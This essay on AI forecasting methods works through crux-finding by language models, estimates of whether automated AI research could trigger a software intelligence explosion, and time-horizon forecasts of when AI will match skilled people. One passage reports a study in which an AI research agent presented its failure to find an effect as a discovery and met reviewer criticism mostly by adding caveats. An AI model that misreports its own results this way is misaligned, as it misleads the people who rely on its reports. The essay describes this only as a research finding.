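The Metaculus result has a simpler explanation. The predictor had only the text of the question, while the forecasts also drew on web searches. Some forecasts about Frontier cited a bankruptcy risk score and the restructuring of a rival airline, which the predictor could have named only if it already had that information. This can't explain the basketball result, because there the predictor received every scouting report. But the basketball forecasts may sometimes have disagreed only because one report included a fact that another left out. A model that read all the reports together might not have identified any source of disagreement.

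Three other models, from different families, also scored below the shuffle on the basketball games. The size of the gap is less certain, because a second set of predictions changed it by about ten points for the Metaculus events. The test also counts every crux equally, so the ones the model failed to predict may not have mattered much to its forecasts.

Reber and colleagues found that models were only about a percentage point better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than the cruxes of another model's. The models seem to have had little special access to their own reasoning, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people.

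Identifying the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than predicting them. For the basketball games, the overlap was 18.8 percent, against 25.1 percent after shuffling, and for the Metaculus events it was no lower than after shuffling. But one basketball forecast covered only 28.6 percent of the cruxes found by comparing the others. A researcher who wants sub-questions from a language model should ask it for several complete forecasts and compare them, instead of asking for a list of cruxes at the start. Comparing all pairs of forecasts for one game cost an estimated six to eight cents. Some of the differences will be mistakes she can correct immediately, such as a wrong number of turnovers, and she can rank the rest by value of information.

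### Systems that write their own sub-questions

Some automated forecasting systems split questions into sub-questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested this on 500 questions. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, which GPT-5 then researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro used the results to make the final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the sub-questions. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4 percent of the samples.

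That is fairly good evidence that the whole procedure helps, but the sub-questions may not be the reason. The system did more research when it used them, and it did that research two days later. Spending the same effort on the original question might have helped just as much. The procedure is also an example of splitting to compute, because the system used forecasts of the sub-questions and didn't wait for the answers.

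The agent had to write sub-questions that differed from one another, whose answers weren't nearly certain, and that a forecaster could answer without knowing the ultimate question. But it didn't have to estimate how far each answer would move the forecast, so it couldn't rank the sub-questions by VOI. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to doing this. It starts with a base probability and adjusts it for one factor at a time, so that people can check each step. This improved forecasts with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes another system, which turns research papers into forecasting questions. It selects the questions partly for importance and tractability, then splits them into parts.

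People disagree about how well language models word such questions. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, described an attempt to have four chatbots write questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty figures being available. Claude wrote about a 50 percent threshold for sanctions without saying how to measure them, and Grok's questions could often be settled only long after the fighting ended. Adler gives examples of these problems but doesn't count them. He writes forecasting questions for Good Judgment and admits that he cares about being replaced.

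Bosse and colleagues had much better results with a system that discards most of the questions it writes. It drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, had AI agents check each one for quality, ambiguity and whether it could be resolved, and kept 1,499. A forecaster who carefully checked 100 of these found three that should be cancelled. From this, they estimate that about 4 percent of the system's questions should be cancelled, compared with about 8 percent of questions on Metaculus. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the system's questions rejected 17 percent as trivial or uninteresting and 8 percent as ambiguous or flawed.

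A precise question is not always useful. In CruxBench, 94 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's cruxes were clear enough to resolve, almost as many as Claude Opus 4.6's, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's had the lowest estimated VOI of any model's. GPT-5.4's cruxes ranked third for moving the market but helped the forecasters only a little. Dai and colleagues noticed that many of them were about announcements and stated intentions rather than actions. Bosse and colleagues found that questions about whether a large institution will do, within three months, what it has announced almost always resolve to no.

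### Newer models and a newer test

AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the correlation with general capability holds, these models should write better cruxes than Claude Opus 4.6 did. A fair test would require new questions, because the newer models may have learned the outcomes of the original 293 in training. Preferably, the new questions would still be open when the models write their cruxes.

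*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) tests a related skill. The researchers gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and left out some of the facts. The models could get these facts by questioning a simulated operator, whose replies the researchers had modelled on 79 sessions with real people. In one task, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changed the best plan, although the two sound equally important. Overall, the models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the similar-sounding facts that didn't.

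Tang and colleagues measure how badly the safest plan could turn out if the planner doesn't know a fact, which is close to measuring decision value. One of their tasks is to choose the most profitable recipe for a sweet. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the planner gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose is worth asking about because it changes the best recipe.

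The models were much better at planning than at finding out what they needed to know. Their first plan was unworkable in 5 to 28 percent of tasks when they had all the facts from the start, and in 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask for them. On the larger tasks, asking more questions didn't fix this.

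## Worked case: whether automated AI research would set off runaway progress

AI companies already use AI to help build better AI. If AI could do all of that work, each improvement would produce AI systems that are better at research or cheaper to run, and these might find the next improvement sooner. A *software intelligence explosion* is runaway progress caused by AI improving AI software, without more computing hardware.

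Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the main reason to expect runaway progress. Once AI automates AI research, better software could speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Experts disagree about this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Most of the 182 people invited were not interviewed, so the study is better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many accept each argument.

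### The belief and its grounds

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion by 2035 at 24 percent. Her figures are invented, but the evidence she goes on to use is real. She thinks AI is 80 percent likely to be able to do the whole of AI research by then. If it can, she gives a 60 percent chance that research pays for itself, meaning that each round of improvements brings the next one sooner. She also gives a 50 percent chance that AI researchers can keep making progress without more computing power for their experiments. She treats these last two as independent, so

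0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in the 1960s that once a machine could outdo people at designing machines, an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because ideas may get harder to find or research may run short of something other than researchers. Economists have a number for each obstacle that can in principle be measured before AI does all the research.

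### Returns to software research

Whether software improvements enable enough further research to sustain progress depends on *r*, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Software efficiency means how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. People find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency tends to take more research than the last. But if AI does the research, each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

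Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and needs 12 months to double the total amount of research ever done. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice, so the chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, which four times as many researchers can do in 6 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.41-fold, and 1.41 times as many researchers need 17 months for that doubling.

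| r | Rise in efficiency with each doubling of research | Months taken by successive doublings of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4-fold | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.41-fold | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

If researchers working at the same time don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. When r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. That can't happen, so some limit that the calculation leaves out would have to stop the process. When r is 0.5, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

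If r were only just above 1, progress would hardly look like an explosion at first. At an r of 1.07, each doubling takes about 5 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, it would take about ten years for the doubling time to fall by half. The researcher therefore needs to know whether r is above 1 and by how much.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill of MIT estimated r in 2025 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. They measured research input by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their results for language models (1.89, range 1.07 to 3.21) and computer vision (1.26, range 0.73 to 2.09). Their central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1. Tadepalli also lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

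Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of input for language models, the staff and computing power at OpenAI. On that measure, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about 3-fold. Dividing the logarithms of the two growth rates gives

r = 1.10 / 1.15 = 0.96

So the choice of what to count as research input roughly halved the estimate for language models, taking it from above 1 to below 1. Both counts leave out relevant research. Counting only papers about language misses some of the work behind modern language models, such as the computer vision research that their "residual connections" drew heavily on. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out what the company learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research would probably raise r, because it has probably grown more slowly than research at companies.

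Another problem is that economists designed the model for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The model has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

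### Replacing computing power with labour

Automated AI researchers need computing power both to think and to run experiments. In a software explosion, the number of researchers soars while the supply of chips stays fixed. Whether progress can continue depends on how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is high, a team can make up for having fewer chips by designing its experiments more carefully. But if each experiment needs a fixed amount of both labour and computing power, σ is zero, and adding researchers without adding chips doesn't speed up progress.

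The usual formula for the combined research effort F is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1. If labour grows without limit while computing power stays fixed, research effort rises to a ceiling whenever σ is below 1.

| σ | Most that unlimited labour could multiply research effort |
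|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure, about 30, for a σ of 0.83. A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year's progress into twelve days. A speed-up with a ceiling is not an explosion in the strict sense, but a government would surely want to know about this one. Our researcher should first decide whether her forecast is about progress that keeps accelerating or progress that becomes, say, ten times faster for a year, because a σ of 0.83 might rule out the first and still allow the second.

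How high r has to be for progress to keep accelerating depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, r has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill guess that this weight is about a third, so r would have to be above about 3, and their central estimate for language models is 1.89. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

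They estimated σ from the mix of staff and computing power at four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. The more a company responded by increasing its computing power per researcher, the easier it is to substitute one for the other. Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes, while their alternative model gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

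The reversal comes from the measure of computing power. The baseline counts the amount of calculation, while the alternative counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. To use invented figures, suppose calculation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Then σ is 2, because the quantity rose by the square of the fall in price. But suppose the company's largest model has also grown, so that an experiment at that size needs 100 times as much calculation. Each experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company can run just as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0 when computing power is counted in experiments.

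The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether researchers need bigger experiments to find improvements that work on the largest AI models as those models grow. If researchers can keep using small experiments of the same size, the baseline is right. If each experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the largest model's size, even a thousandth, then experiments grow as fast as the AI models do, and the alternative is right.

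The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Their only report of how a company divided its computing power put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power and final training runs only 10 percent. The error would affect σ if the true ratio drifted over the decade, but not if the ratio was off by the same proportion every year.

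The baseline result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell to 0.89. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but the baseline estimate is above 1 and this one is below it. To get a more reliable estimate, researchers would need yearly records from each company of how much computing power went to experiments and how large those experiments were.

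### Experiments, and whether they come too early

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and should run experiments instead. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many improvements each team finds. If teams with little computing power find almost as many, computing power is less of a bottleneck. They also want to test whether improvements that work on small models still work on large ones. Other experiments would measure how much progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. If most of it comes from data, they would think runaway progress less likely.

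These experiments are expensive, and only a company that can afford to train a leading model can test an improvement at that size. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, suggest some cheaper versions. AI agents could replace the human researchers in the experiment on budgets. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If the typical answers were 10, 20 and 90 percent, that would suggest that each input is of little use without more of the other. The answers would be informed guesses, and a survey might take weeks rather than years.

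One critic agrees that the existing data are poor but doubts that experiments in the next year or two would help much. The objection is based on the *apple-picking model*, in which improvements hang at different heights and each generation of AI can reach only some of them. A new AI model quickly finds the improvements it can, and progress then slows until people discover something new or a better AI model arrives. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

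If AI can do only part of the research, its returns will diminish and no explosion will follow. But the models that predict an explosion mostly assume AI can do all of it. An experiment with today's AI could therefore show sharply diminishing returns even if an explosion were coming. The critic still wants companies to prepare the experiments now, so they can run them cheaply once AI is close to doing all of the research.

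The objection is strong against the budget experiment. Doubling the number of researchers on a team shows how the team copes with twice the labour, but σ might be quite different with a thousand times the labour. The objection is weaker against the tests on models of different sizes, because whether a person or an AI found an improvement on a small model doesn't affect whether it also works on a large one. Those results could still go out of date if AI became much better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

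### Whether AI can do the whole job

Most tests of AI on AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the time needed to train a model. They don't test whether it can decide what to study or recognise when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call *shadow evaluations*. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, further credit for computing power, and web access to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then reviewed it.

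The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented its failure to find an effect as a discovery. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts dozens of times, and they never recommended accepting one. They found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

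Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the agent software its developer had built for it, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Both models are now several releases old. The result shows that in mid-2026, agents could do the engineering but not the whole job. It is weak evidence about how soon that will change.

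A newer benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), gives agents a research direction chosen by the original paper's author and grades their work against that author's criteria. This tests whether an agent can carry out a scientist's idea, which is easier than choosing one. A researcher who wants to know when AI will do the whole job should follow tests of both skills, because scores for carrying out ideas could rise months or years before scores for choosing them.

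### What companies could report

Companies already hold much of the missing data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. Several bear on r and σ. For r, companies could report how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same score on a test, and how many researchers they employ. For σ, they could report how they divide computing power among their activities and what share of research spending goes to computing power. Chan and colleagues consider the figures on staff and spending fairly easy to produce. Since some are commercially sensitive, they suggest companies could report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

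None of these figures is enough by itself to estimate σ. If a rising share of spending goes to computing power, AI might be replacing researchers, or experiments might only be getting bigger. An estimate would also require the prices of labour and computing power, and some way to tell these explanations apart.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such figures could be used. They measure general capability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the returns to research at about 1, which means progress can sustain its own acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research productivity, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

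Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is growing.

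The threshold depends heavily on r, the returns to research. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, each point would have to add only about 8 percent, and the reported 9 percent would already be enough. Because one disputed number can reverse this comparison, the researcher can't conclude much from it, and better estimates of r would be worth having.

### Which answer would help most

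Tadepalli has worked out which measurements would be most informative, using a model in which progress can stall in two ways. AI might not learn to do new research tasks fast enough, or it might not become cheap enough at the tasks it can already do. An explosion requires fast progress on both, which means returns above 1 for each. The central estimates are 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for becoming cheaper, with wide ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, respectively.

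Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the published evidence, and 49 percent of the runs led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The comparison between the inputs is more useful. Learning how fast software efficiency is growing would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. (Tadepalli measures uncertainty by variance, so this ranks questions by the expected squared change in the forecast, not by entropy.) None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli uses four estimates of this growth, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

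But Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Its σ measures how easily AI labour can replace human labour across research tasks, so the ranking can't show whether the other σ, from Whitfill and Wu, matters more. Our researcher can use the VOI formula to make a rough comparison from the three probabilities she started with.

| Question | Chance of a yes | Forecast after a yes | VOI (bits) |
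|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to do the whole of AI research by 2035? | 80% | 30% | 0.09 |
| Is r above 1? | 60% | 40% | 0.21 |
| Can labour replace computing power (σ above 1)? | 50% | 48% | 0.30 |

If the answer to any of these questions were no, her forecast would fall to zero, so she learns most from the question she thinks is most likely to get a no. Someone who was confident about σ and doubtful about r would put r first. She would put tests of what AI can do last because she already expects AI to pass them eventually, even though they get the most attention.

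She can't look up σ, but she can ask a narrower question, which is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this point, and it now looks like the most informative sub-question. If experiments do have to grow, limited computing power will probably stop an explosion whatever the value of r, and if they don't, r determines whether one happens. Researchers can also start studying this before AI can do all of the research itself.

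The same experiments would help measure efficiency growth, Tadepalli's top priority. The lowest of the four estimates comes from a team that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The team traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose benefit does not depend on the amount of computing power accounted for only about a 2.6-fold gain. If that is right, much of the progress in software has relied on growing computing power, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth.

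She could start by collecting published improvements that researchers have tested on models of several sizes, and checking how often the best choice on a small model was still the best on a large one. Her evidence would be incomplete because the largest models are private. A mixed result would leave her unsure, and even a clear one might not persuade anyone else.

In January 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop on this subject. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each side starts from assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a real limit, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that they think someone will soon fix. If AI automates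 more and more research tasks, people who expect fast progress think the rest will follow, while people who expect slow progress reply that the easy tasks came first.

Toner and colleagues still want the data, because some of the ways they think automation might proceed lead to different expectations. In one, AI speeds up parts of the work, but the tasks it can't do hold back the rest. In another, the *expanding pie*, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. If the expanding pie is right, we would expect people at AI companies to keep taking on new kinds of tasks as AI takes over the old ones, whereas if an explosion is coming, we would expect them to be running out of things to do.

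Before studying how improvements carry over from small models to large ones, the researcher could ask someone from each side to predict the result. If their predictions match, she will still learn something about σ, but, as with the forecasts of extinction, the result is unlikely to bring the two sides closer together.

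## Worked case: when AI will match skilled people

AI research can run away only once AI can do the research, so forecasting this depends partly on an older question: when will AI match skilled people at their work? That question is vague and hard to test. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a critique from 2023, mentions a forecaster who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI. Since 2020, researchers have replaced the date with a series of questions about things they could measure: how much computation it would take to train such an AI, how much text an AI could write before a reader noticed it was AI, and how long a task it could finish.

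### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody could observe how much computation it would take to train such an AI, so she used estimates from biology, which she called anchors. Her lowest anchor, about 10²⁴ operations, was the computation a human brain performs in its first 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, if it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Her highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems had performed during evolution. Most of the anchors in between were based on how much training a neural network comparable to the brain might need.

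She spread her probability across the anchors, then asked when a developer could afford the computation. That depended on how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed, how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how quickly spending rises. Her median date was about 2050. In a simplified form, the calculation is

years to wait = log₁₀(computation needed / computation affordable now) / (a + h + s)

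where a, h and s are the yearly gains from algorithms, hardware and spending, in powers of ten. Suppose the gap is ten powers of ten, which is an invented figure. Take rates close to Cotra's: algorithms halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, its price also halves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years. Together these gain 0.39 powers of ten a year, so the wait is 26 years. (This leaves out a quicker rise in spending that she expected before 2025.) The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

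| Assumption | Years to wait |
|---|---|
| Starting rates | 26 |
| Price of computation halves every 2 years, or every 3 | 24 or 27 |
| Computation needed is 1,000 times lower, or 1,000 times higher | 18 or 33 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 15 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and training computation grows fourfold | 10 |

The last two rows use trends that Epoch AI later measured. Two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimated that image-recognition algorithms were improving by 0.4 powers of ten a year, according to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*. At that rate, which is 2.5-fold a year, the computation needed halves every nine months. An earlier OpenAI study had estimated a halving time of 16 months. In 2024, Epoch also estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing at least fourfold a year.

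Plenty of data existed on hardware prices, but any plausible answer would move the date by only a year or two. Even these prices were not always clear. *Hurdles* gives the example of the start-up Inflection, which raised money from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid them for chips and data centres, so nobody could say exactly what its computation had cost. The choice of anchor could move the date by decades, but no experiment could show which anchor was right. Algorithmic efficiency mattered a great deal and researchers could measure it, so it was the best of these topics to study.

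They could measure it for image recognition, at least. Some improvements, such as a better way to train any neural network, help the whole field, while others, such as better preparation of one set of images, help only with those images. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, looking back at the report, commented that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

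### Fooling a reader

Epoch's next model, the *Direct Approach* of 2023, starts from an AI model's *loss* instead of from biology. Loss measures how badly the AI predicts the next piece of text. It falls in a regular way as developers use more computation, so Epoch could extrapolate it. The lower the loss, the more text a judge has to read before she can tell the AI's writing from a person's. Epoch assumed that the AI is as good at science as a scientist if she can't tell their papers apart after reading them in full.

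Suppose each word gives an ideal judge 0.001 bits of evidence, on average. To go from even odds to 90 percent certainty (odds of 9 to 1), she needs log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so she has to read about 3,170 words. A human judge uses the evidence less well. If she needs ten times as much text, the AI can fool her for about 31,700 words, far longer than most papers. If she needs only twice as much, she will catch it after about 6,340 words, before the end of an 8,000-word paper.

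Epoch combined this with projections for algorithms, spending and hardware, and got a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2033. Convergence Analysis varied the judge's handicap and the length of text required, and found that the date was fairly sensitive to both. Both inputs were guesses, although Epoch's report described an experiment that could measure the handicap. A researcher ranking sub-questions by value of information would probably have run that experiment before refining any of the trends.

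She would still have had to assume that writing like a scientist means being able to do science. Loss also leaves out much of what developers now do to improve their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026, a month after OpenAI published its own.

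### The time horizon

In March 2025 METR introduced a measure that starts from tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

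P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

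This question is tractable because METR can measure a new model in a week or two, and the growth between models gives a rate to extrapolate. The rate has been rising. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), puts it at about 110 days (3.6 months). It also reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

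METR needed the new tasks because it had warned in May that its old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours. New tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If models keep improving at this rate, a question that was cheap to answer in 2025 may soon be too expensive for a small organisation to answer.

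The doubling time seems more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

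The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. We don't yet know whether difficulty stays about the same or rises steeply between a week and a year.

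### From a horizon to a date

To turn 27 hours into a date, a forecaster has to choose a length of task that counts as matching a skilled person. She also has to assume that the doubling continues and that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. If she chooses a working month, about 167 hours, and starts from November 2026, the wait is

log₂(167 / 27) × 3.6 = 9.5 months

| Assumption | Date |
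|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| The true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter | January 2028 |
| The horizon doubles every 7 months | June 2028 |
| Tasks have to be a working year long | October 2028 |
| The horizon on ordinary work is 33 times shorter | March 2029 |
| It is 33 times shorter and doubles half as fast | June 2031 |

The 33 comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam estimated the horizons from a general index of capability rather than from METR's own measurements.

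At the current rate, AI would close a 33-fold gap in 18 months, so the gap's size alone doesn't rule out the forecast. Whether the gap is growing matters more. Naam thinks it is, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this view some support. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

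Some evidence points the other way. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. A forecaster would expect this if the gap were constant. But those data are less robust, and most of the tasks still had clear criteria for success. METR's November update included some tasks that didn't. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

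The choice of a month or a year is also doubtful, since long projects usually consist of shorter ones. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that much long software work can be split up in a similar way. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project and assign parts to others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, but it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. A forecaster who waits for year-long horizons could then be several doublings too late.

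*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated progress at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending and could no longer grow as quickly. METR's figure in November was still 3.6 months.

### Whether the forecasts improved

Nobody has compared forecasters who used these measures with similar forecasters who didn't, so the evidence that the measures helped is indirect. People have generally expected too little AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

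| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
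| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
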